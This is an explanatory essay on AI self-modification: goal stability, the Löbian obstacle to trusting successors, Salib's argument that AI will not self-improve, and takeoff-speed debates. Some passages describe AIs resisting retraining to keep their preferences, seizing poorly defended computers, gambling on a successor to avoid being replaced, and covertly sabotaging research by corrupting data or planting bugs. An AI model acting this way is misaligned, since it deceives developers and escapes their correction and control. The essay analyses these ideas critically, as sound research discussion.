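Discounting makes this possible. In the chess example the agent can expect 6 at best. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the agent considers a version of itself that plays perfectly for 39 games and deliberately loses every game from the 40th onwards. The loss at step 40 is 6, but discounted to step 1 it is only 6 × 0.9³⁹, or about 0.099. That is within the agent's margin of error, so it may adopt this version. The formula allows a loss of 0.26 at step 10, 0.74 at step 20 and 2.1 at step 30. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and the initial error is the same fraction of the total, the agent can't lose everything until step 409.

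These losses are averages over everything that might happen, and an agent can fail much sooner in an unlucky case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first opponent plays a rare opening. The agent might adopt a version that loses every later game if it sees that opening. The loss would be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 when the opening came up, but only 0.054 on average, which is again within the margin of error.

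The other imperfections concern the agent's knowledge. It may have a slightly wrong utility function, assign slightly wrong probabilities to what it will observe, or discount the future too heavily. If it still optimises perfectly, the ability to modify itself does not make its losses grow with time, because it never adopts a version that looks worse by its own almost correct standards. An error of up to ε in the utility function costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10, and the limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An error of 0.01 in the agent's probabilities costs at most

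2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 1.65.

The guarantee is useful only if the errors are small in every situation. Once the error in the utility function reaches 0.5, the formula allows a loss of 10, the largest possible. The hypothetical maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors would be badly wrong wherever the red things and the doors were different objects, and perfect optimisation would preserve that mistake rather than correct it.

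How much the exponential losses matter depends on why the agent discounts the future. Someone who really cares less about later games loses at most ε, judged from the start. The losses are a problem if designers care about the distant future and added the discount only because optimising over long periods was too hard to compute. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely.

Their result is also for the worst case, in which the agent's mistakes fall in the most damaging places, it can make any change to itself, and nobody can correct it. They do not claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew it was unreliable would be more reluctant to modify itself, and point out that its reasoning about its own unreliability could contain the same errors. But the result means we can't infer from the 2016 theorem that an almost perfectly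 rational agent must stay close to its original goal.

### Does a powerful AI need a fixed goal?

All these results assume an agent with a utility function. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have a goal that never changes.

The post uses the word "wrapper" for a structure that many arguments about AI take for granted, in which an outermost loop pursues one fixed goal and decides when to use the AI's abilities, such as playing chess or inferring what people are thinking. The AI's competence comes from those abilities, since the goal of maximising paperclips doesn't help it choose a chess move. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and their goals change over time, often with their approval. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent which already had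 a wrapper would defend its goal, but objects that this doesn't explain why a wrapper would form. Whether an AGI has a wrapper affects how dangerous it would be, since one without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, also uses humans as a test. If AIs could have any motivation that humans have, then humans should show the drives that Omohundro predicts. But humans do not maximise expected utility and do not often try to become more rational. The general claim therefore needs further assumptions. One candidate is that advanced AIs will be better able than humans to modify themselves, as Byrnes expects.

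A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argued that unstable goals tend to become stable. The commenter imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, and the werewolf has a similar reason to get rid of Alice's goals. Both might prefer to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal, because otherwise they will waste effort undoing each other's work. This is a plausible account of how a wrapper could form in an agent that notices its goals shifting and can bind its future self. It should not reassure designers much, though, because the stable goal may be one side's or a compromise, and need not be the one they intended.

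Another participant thought that a learning system has many values rather than a single goal, and that these values depend on the situation and change as the system meets new situations. For example, someone with ordinary rules against stealing and killing may find that these rules don't help them choose a charity. They might adopt a form of utilitarianism for that purpose, adjusted so that it doesn't override their existing rules. Their existing values give them a reason to adopt a new one, which we wouldn't expect from Omohundro's argument. But the same participant thought that sufficiently rational values inside one system would bargain to reach a joint policy, and that the system would then behave as though it had a utility function. A third participant proposed that an AI made of many separate parts might run an internal market, much like Salamon's economy, with no pressure to settle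 on one goal.

Some of the danger remains even without a fixed goal. One reply pointed out that a mind which keeps changing what it pursues will still adopt most convergent strategies. It can also have large effects on the world only if its actions build on one another, so its behaviour must be at least roughly consistent. According to this reply, theorists study fixed goals partly because they are easier to analyse. It is very hard to predict anything about a mind that might rewrite its whole way of working.

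A fixed goal doesn't have to make an AI dogmatic, either. Another participant in the discussion of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* described an approach associated with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an AI tries to find out what people want while acting on its best estimate. If it were 95% confident that people would like it to fetch coffee, but thought there was a 5% chance that it had misunderstood them disastrously, it would investigate before acting. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the AI could keep the same utility function of satisfying people's wishes and change only its beliefs about what those wishes are. It would then have no reason to stop learning, although it would still resist any attempt to replace the underlying goal.

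The participants disagreed most about how strongly powerful AIs would be drawn towards a fixed goal. A later commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* called the pull "absolutely tiny, if at all present", compared with that of goals people deliberately specify. The commenter argued that a strong pull would have made humans strategic by nature, which they plainly aren't, and that what an AI learns has always depended heavily on its training data. Someone else thought one could consistently believe that the first AI to transform the world will probably lack a single final goal and that a sufficiently advanced AI will have one. In experiments since late 2024, some models have acted to keep their existing preferences through further training. An AI can therefore defend its current values without being a perfect optimiser, whether or not those values have settled into a single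 goal.

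## Can an agent justify trusting a successor smarter than itself?

An agent that wants its goal to survive has to judge each successor before building it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent could do this because it already knew the value of every policy open to it. A real agent usually wants a smarter successor because it can't work out the best policy itself, so it has to approve decisions it could not have made.

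### Approving decisions one cannot predict

An agent cannot vet a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation and checking each action. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that an agent able to do this would already know all of its successor's decisions, so the successor would be no smarter than the agent itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

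An agent can still make more general predictions about a smarter one. A chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, or she could play them herself, but she can be fairly sure that she will lose, because she knows the grandmaster is trying to win and is very good at chess. In Vingean reflection, an agent reasons in this way about a smarter agent, drawing conclusions from its design or record without computing its individual actions.

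Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Existing methods of program verification might show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would be much harder to verify because it has more freedom and will think of strategies that nobody has listed. If people build an AI that becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, the outcome depends on whether the original AI reasoned correctly about systems like the general.

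MIRI's researchers began with formal logic because engineers already use it where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They soon found that an agent that relies on proof can't approve even a copy of itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam above a town. It has a theory T, a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference that covers arithmetic and describes how the dam works. It may take an action only if T proves that the action will keep the town dry. The controller now considers handing over to a faster successor with the same theory and the same rule. Building the successor is also an action, so it needs a proof that this will keep the town dry. It would like to argue as follows:

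1. The successor acts only when T proves that the action is safe. (The controller can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

This argument respects the Vingean principle because it doesn't mention any particular action. The problem is step 2. The controller can use only what T proves, so T would have to prove, for each action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". T can express such statements because sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers and T covers arithmetic.

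In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a theory T of this kind proves a statement of the form "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S.

His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". The sentence refers to itself, but logicians know how to construct such sentences within arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Then:

1. If T proves L, T also proves S. A proof of L is a proof of "if T proves L, then S", and T can confirm that it proves L by checking that proof. Together these give S. T can carry out all of this reasoning itself.
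2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then S".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can check this new proof of L, and by the statement in step 2 it concludes S.

Suppose opening every gate at once would flood the town, and let S be the false claim that it is safe. If T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T also proves S. If T proves the same conditional for every statement, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. A consistent theory can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it already proves. The controller would have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, which is what it was trying to avoid.

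The name "Löbian obstacle" comes from the paper announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One critic thought the difficulty was that some safe modifications can't be proved safe, and that giving them up was no great loss. A defender of MIRI's work replied that the work had started by requiring a proof for each modification. The obstacle is more serious than the critic thought because it rules out a successor that reasons exactly as its parent does.

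### Ways round the obstacle

The natural way around this problem is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T together with the axiom "whatever T proves is true". Löb's theorem allows this because T₁ asserts the soundness of T, not its own. A controller that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T, so the sequence of approved successors ends there.

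A still stronger theory T₂ could justify trusting T₁, and so on, but a controller that kept replacing itself would still eventually reach T. Each successor would have to use a weaker theory than the last, so it could justify less, even though it may think faster. A controller that started with T₁₀₀₀ and replaced itself every day would reach T in less than three years. There is even a theory that justifies trusting all of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on at once. A controller that used it could give its successor any theory in the series, but it would have to choose one, and later successors would then descend from that theory to T.

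A reader of the 2013 paper suggested instead that the controller require only that its successor never act without a proof in T. The controller can establish this from the successor's code without trusting T. But then no later version could adopt a better theory. The controller would also have no proof that its successor will keep the town dry, so obeying the rule would have replaced the goal that the rule was meant to serve.

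Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe cleverer constructions. One of them, due to Herreshoff, is an endless chain of theories. The nth theory consists of ordinary arithmetic and the assumption that the next theory is right unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, which is much stronger than arithmetic. Each agent can check its own number and then trust its successor. If set theory is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, no number encodes such a proof and the chain never ends. Arithmetic can't prove that set theory is consistent, so none of the agents can prove that the chain is endless, and this is how the construction avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem. The drawback is that each agent's trust depends on a fact about set theory that is unrelated to dams.

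Another construction, developed by Fallenstein, lets every generation use the same theory, which contains a number κ of unspecified value. If κ is above zero and a successor proves something about κ, the parent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Suppose each controller has to prove that the town will stay dry for κ days. Today's controller checks that its own action is safe for one day. It knows that tomorrow's controller will act only on a proof that the town will stay dry for κ more days, from which today's controller may conclude that it will stay dry for κ − 1 more days. That makes κ days in total, so today's controller can approve its successor, which can reason the same way about its own successor. However, κ is finite, so no controller ever proves that the town will stay dry forever.

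Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took this approach further in 2015, using HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They implemented a rule that allows the step from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself, and showed how to extend it to systems that replace themselves. They assumed the existence of large cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove to exist. The version for self-replacement needs an infinite hierarchy of them. They showed that a computer can check such reasoning in detail, but an agent that used it would have to accept much stronger assumptions than its work on a dam requires.

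### Evidence in place of proof

Real AI systems are unlikely to decide everything by formal proof. A capable AI could treat its successors as engineers treat new programs, by testing them, watching how they perform and keeping a copy of the old version. It would also assign probabilities to its beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

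Soares and Fallenstein respond to the point about testing by citing an experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm designing an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. A system smarter than its testers could find many more such solutions, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

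Testing may also be unable to confirm the required reliability. A defender of MIRI's approach asked critics to imagine a person copied into software who then makes a billion changes to their own mind. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion. Confirming this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. The defender thought that only formally verified proofs could provide such assurance.

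This argument is strong when an AI makes a long series of changes that nobody can reverse. An AI that makes ten large changes, which people or other systems can undo, needs far less assurance about each one. Proof also leaves some risk, because it shows only what follows from a theory. If the theory is wrong about the hardware or surroundings, a billion proven changes could all fail for the same reason.

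Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. One of these is the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. If it fully trusts its future self, it can conclude that the button will get pressed later and leave it alone today. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button. Fallenstein's κ construction prevents this because the agent has to allow for κ being zero, in which case it can't rely on its successor at all. So besides escaping Löb's theorem, the agent has to trust its successor enough to hand over its work, but not so much that it assumes the work will get done regardless of its own actions.

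### Trust without certainty

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the most developed theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and takes the share's price as its probability. The prices must be such that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

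Such a reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs. If it supposes that in a year it will give some conjecture a probability of at least 90%, then under that supposition it already gives the conjecture a probability of at least about 90%. It doesn't need to know what argument will persuade it, so this is a form of Vingean reflection. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the theory sets no practical limit on how long that takes. It also covers only the later beliefs of the same reasoner, so it doesn't directly apply to a successor with a new design or to whether that successor will make good choices.

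Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. This definition also covers people deciding whether to rely on an AI, and an AI deciding whether to interfere with the people who supervise it.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Under most decision theories, the agent should refuse once the coin has landed heads, because paying would only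 lose it $10. An agent that follows one of these theories therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it would pay anyway.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without one. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, the two plans are worth the same. But this agent never has to trust a successor, because it has already made every future decision, which no real agent could do.

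In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but its choices can work against each other. Suppose someone offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second try and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it chose red before, then red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. It chooses red, although always choosing green would have paid more. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change itself.

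Their main theorem assumes that such traps don't arise, and that each modification fixes the agent's response to just one situation without setting off further modifications. Under these assumptions, an agent has no reason to force a later choice instead of leaving it to its later self. It knows that its later self will pick whatever looks best by the same rule, and it expects the result to be at least as good as anything it could impose now. The agent can conclude this without knowing which action its later self will take, as the Vingean principle requires.

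Much of the difficulty now lies in the assumptions, which require the agent to know, or at least not underestimate, how valuable its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues liken this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. They expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in better theorems, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is when its consequences never end.

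They describe their results as mathematical sketches and see logical induction as the starting point for a more realistic theory. The two can't yet be combined, because an updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to compute. They conjecture that extra conditions on those beliefs would solve this, but they call even the theorem they hope for "woefully unrealistic".

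### Salib's argument that AI will not want to improve itself

If trust in a smarter successor is so hard to justify, a sensible AI might prefer not to build one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, defends this conclusion without using any logic or decision theory. He starts from the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI, and Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies them to the AI itself. His argument needs four premises:

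- An improved version may have different goals, and would pursue them more effectively than the original could resist.
- Aligning the improved version with its own goals is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.
- An AI will recognise this danger before it becomes able to improve itself, and will become able to improve itself before it can solve alignment.
- AIs that don't want to be improved can keep one another, and perhaps people, from doing it.

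Salib defends the second premise by arguing that an AI may not be able to simply copy its goal into its successor, because an AI that has gone through training may not know what its goal is. His example is an AI that was rewarded for producing paperclips, which it made by bending wire. It may have come to value bending metal for its own sake. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be better at producing paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a rival for the world's metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goal among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do for the systems they build.

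He cites a real case of a trained system acquiring the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual environment where each chest required a key and keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

The dam controller can read its successor's code and confirm that the goal is the same, but it can't show that their shared reasoning is sound. The paperclip AI can't even establish that the goals match, so a solution to the Löbian obstacle wouldn't help it until it understood its own parameters.

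The third premise concerns the order in which abilities appear. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks by far the most likely is that an AI first becomes able to recognise the danger of improving itself, then to improve itself, and last to align the result. To see the danger, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding, plus skill in machine learning beyond the current state of the art. Alignment comes last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned, so anyone trying to build an aligned one will probably learn how to build a capable one first. As evidence, he notes that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading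 model when he wrote, could also explain the argument but was not very good at research.

He predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Salib accepts that an AI that solved alignment could then improve itself without limit. He thinks this is less worrying than it seems, because if alignment were easier than improving AI, then people, who can already improve AI, would probably soon solve it themselves.

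Critics of the argument replied that an AI might not have to solve the general problem. It could start with changes that hardly threaten its goals, such as running on faster chips, acquiring better information or using new tools. It could also run copies of itself on a research task and delete them afterwards. Each gain would make it better at judging the next change. Salib objects that copies may become competitors if an AI's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". He says that rewarding an AI for its own output tends to produce such goals. Better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would notice. Discussing an earlier draft, he agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but expected them to produce smaller gains.

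The critics seem to have the stronger arguments. Small gains can add up, so an AI that improved slowly through safe steps would not level off for long. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check its successors than an AI that cared about everything people value. An AI that learns to pass on its own goals has solved alignment only for itself, which does not protect people if those goals are bad.

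Critics also proposed making changes gradually and keeping backups, but Salib, commenting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, replied that a successor with changed goals would not want to go back. Shah suggested testing each change on a copy first. This would help, although a copy that had acquired new goals might behave well until the test ended.

### Indifference to the risk

An AI could also understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Even if self-improvement requires an AI to understand goals, the AI may not care whether its present goals survive. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would lose nothing if its successor wanted something else afterwards. Even if such AIs were rare, selection could make them important, because they would improve while AIs that held back stayed as they were.

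Even an AI that cares a great deal about its goals might risk building a successor that doesn't share them. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that people will soon replace it with a system that has other goals. If it builds a successor that could prevent the replacement and has a 40% chance of sharing its goals, it raises their chance of surviving from 10% to 40%. An AI that is more likely to be replaced has reason to accept a less reliable successor. Salib himself expects people to stop running old models when they have better ones, which would give AIs a reason to gamble.

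He does consider an AI that starts improving itself before it sees the danger. He argues that it would stop once it became capable enough to see the danger, which should happen at about human level, since nearly all people can follow the argument. This reply works if the AI is ignorant of the danger, but an AI that is indifferent to it has no reason to stop.

### Improvement by people

People can train a more capable model regardless of the existing model's goals. Salib acknowledges this and warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. His prediction that progress will level off therefore depends on his fourth premise, that AIs could prevent further improvement.

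He thinks AIs might coordinate better than people do. At first there would be few AIs capable of self-improvement, perhaps only one. They might also be able to read each other's code, and theory suggests that this can help. Soares and Fallenstein mention work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from proving that everything it proves is true, shows that such a proof does exist.

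For trained networks, this hope conflicts with the rest of the argument. If an AI can't find its own goals among billions of parameters, it probably can't find another AI's intentions there either. Salib notes in passing that reading another AI's code may be a hard problem. Exact copies might still predict one another, but AIs from different companies would have to rely on each other's behaviour and promises, much as people do.

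Agreement among the AIs would not be enough to stop people from building better models. Salib suggests that the AIs might also corrupt research data, put bugs in code, damage hardware or produce misleading results. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from superintelligence. But an AI that did this undetected would already be deceiving its developers, and they would have no assurance that it would deceive them only to slow research.

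He also leaves out systems that people use as tools to improve AI. A narrow program with no model of its own goals can't foresee losing them, so his argument gives it no reason to hold back. He calls this possibility a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement.

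## Why might systems below human level have little effect on later ones?

If people can use narrow programs to improve AI, systems well below human level might strongly influence later ones. The opposing view is that what happens before AI reaches human level will have little effect on the powerful systems that come later.

### Who holds this view

Systems below human level might have little effect on later ones for two reasons. First, they may speed up AI research only slightly, because people will still have to do whatever AI can't. Second, developers may build each strong system from scratch, so that it keeps few of the goals or flaws of weaker ones. Either reason could hold without the other. A model that doesn't speed up research may still pass on its flaws if it labels its successor's training data. Equally, a program that doubles the pace of chip design may have no influence on the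 next model's goals.

Nobody seems to have defended in print the strong form, which combines both versions and allows no exceptions. Yudkowsky comes closest to the bottleneck version. In September 2021, after his conversation with Ngo, he wrote that he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. But in the same replies he described a scenario in which an AI inside a company helps to build smaller AIs before its next generation starts to work on itself, so he accepts that weak systems can contribute something. The fresh-start version has no prominent defender. It rests mostly on how developers train models today, and on some theorists' belief that powerful AI will work differently from present systems.

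### Why partial automation may add little

A typical AI experiment needs an idea, some code, time on a computing cluster and someone to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the other steps still take as long as before.

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work s times and the rest continues at its old pace. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole speeds up by a factor of

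1/((1 − f) + f/s).

The work that AI doesn't do limits how much AI can speed up a project. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6. If AI does only 26% of the work, the speed-up stays below 1/0.74, or about 1.35, however fast the AI is.

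| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Automating 99% of the research instead of 95% raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times, and full automation removes this limit. An AI that can do nearly all of the research may therefore have much less effect than one that can do all of it, which is the best argument for the bottleneck version.

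The same arithmetic also shows that weak systems have little effect only while they do a modest share of the work or do their share only a little faster than people would. A speed-up of 3.6 would fit a year of research into less than three and a half months, yet the AI responsible would still be below human level in the sense used here, since people would be doing a fifth of the work.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of research tasks. If AI makes code quick to write, researchers can gain more than the formula predicts by switching to ideas that need a lot of code. They gain less than it predicts if AI creates new work, such as checking code. If the 80% in the example is all coding, and checking the AI's code takes a quarter as long as writing it used to take, the project needs 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.48 of its former time. The speed-up falls from 3.6 to about 2.1.

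AI research has bottlenecks other than people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, models how AI might accelerate AI research. Two of them summarised it in a research note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain how much faster algorithms would improve if models became more capable. The bottleneck version of the argument depends on this effect being small for weak systems.

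### The threshold argument

Another reason to discount weak systems, from Yudkowsky, is that their improvements may die out. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who puts $100 into a bond at 5% and withdraws the interest each year has $350 in total after 50 years, but someone who reinvests it has about $1,147. An AI's progress compounds in the same way when it uses its improvements to make further ones. Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out quickly or accelerate sharply ("go FOOM"). He considered steady progress at a pace people could follow unlikely, because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

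He also compared it to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads on average to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, a single improvement by a human researcher eventually yields

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

improvements in total. With k at 0.5 this is 2, and the process needs another push from people to continue. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed to the "very huge gap" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, one initial improvement produces about 22,000 new ones per round if k is 1.001, but only about one 22,000th of an improvement if k is 0.999.

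An AI below the threshold might improve itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. Yudkowsky considered this a standstill, but thought the AI could escape it by taking over poorly defended computers or renting a larger cluster. Each improvement would then apply to far more hardware and be more likely to lead to others, just as adding uranium can make a nuclear pile critical. He expected the sharpest break when an AI became able to do AI theory, and could therefore rewrite an AI textbook as well as its own code.

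Readers of the 2008 post raised two good objections. One was that a growth rate can take any value, so no special line separates slow from fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by arguing that people regard only a narrow range of speeds as normal, and an AI is unlikely to fall within it. The other objection was that AI starts on a human timescale, because people do all the early work of improving it and will keep supplying its parts for some time.

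The size of k and the length of each round matter as much as the threshold. If k is 1.001, the number of new improvements per round takes about 693 rounds to double. In a uranium pile, that many rounds pass almost at once, but if each round is a three-month training run for a new model, they take 173 years. Weak systems can also have a large effect below the threshold. If k is 0.9, each improvement that people make eventually leads to ten in total, counting itself. The threshold argument therefore supports the bottleneck version only if k rises quickly from a low value to well above 1.

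*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar quantity, which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, AI can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid below it. If the model is right, the lack of a visible acceleration would be poor evidence that weak systems are not yet shaping their successors.

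### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He also argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

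Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but thought it might come only a month, or even an hour, before the great one. He also argued that a system with 95% of the final technology need not have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. AlphaGo added few new techniques to those of earlier programs, but it broke the trend in performance at Go.

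Christiano had already argued that natural selection did not favour usefulness in chimpanzees, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. Developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to increase more smoothly in AI systems. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what is possible, because a few genetic changes to an ape brain opened up many new domains at once.

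Much of this exchange was about economic output, which is a poor measure of what weak systems do for AI research. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use if approval takes months. But an AI company can start using a better programming tool the same day. The economy might therefore grow at its usual rate while weak systems make work on later ones considerably faster.

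Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to self-improvement in a later exchange, where they discussed measuring how well AI can advance AI research without human input. Christiano expected this ability to rise continuously, so that when AI took over the research from people, it would at first improve at about the same pace as before. If human researchers had been doubling some measure of ability every year, the AIs that replaced them would also take about a year for the next doubling, and later doublings would take less time. Yudkowsky thought that somewhere above the level at which AI took over, progress would suddenly become much faster, as it had when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

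*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 post by Soares and Bensinger, defended MIRI's early interest in the subject. Christiano commented that AI research is just one of the things people do, and that he saw no reason for AI to become good at it unusually early. He guessed that AI would overtake people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it overtook them at AI research, though he called these numbers made up. He thought AI would be contributing to its own improvement well before any dramatic takeoff. He was encouraged by the coding models of the time, which had learned to program with much the same tools and styles as people. In 2008 Yudkowsky had compared human programmers to painters who lack a visual cortex, but Christiano thought modern AI did not fit the picture of a machine with a special sense for code.

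Soares replied that his expectation of a sudden jump did not depend on self-improvement, because natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold without help from human AI researchers, and training might do the same for an AI. He added that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean design than in a huge, opaque model, so it might not matter until after the most dangerous period. His argument may support the view that earlier systems have little effect better than the uranium pile does. If ordinary training produces the jump, earlier AIs need not have contributed much to it, even if they were able to improve themselves.

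Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, which falls between these positions. In the model, early AIs speed up AI research a little, intermediate ones somewhat more, and those close to human level many times over. This matches the arithmetic of partial automation. If the model is right, someone looking only at the early stage would find the bottleneck version convincing until shortly before it proved wrong.

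### Many tools or one mind

Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought useful technology depends on many contributors. He opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools for improving tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson and Yudkowsky then discussed the closest real case Hanson knew of, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart.

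In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

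According to Hanson, one competitor can pull far ahead of the others if past success makes the next success easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. Its lead shrinks if information leaks out, or if competitors share standards or need one another's products. He thought leaks had kept the gains from farming and industry fairly widespread, and expected this to continue.

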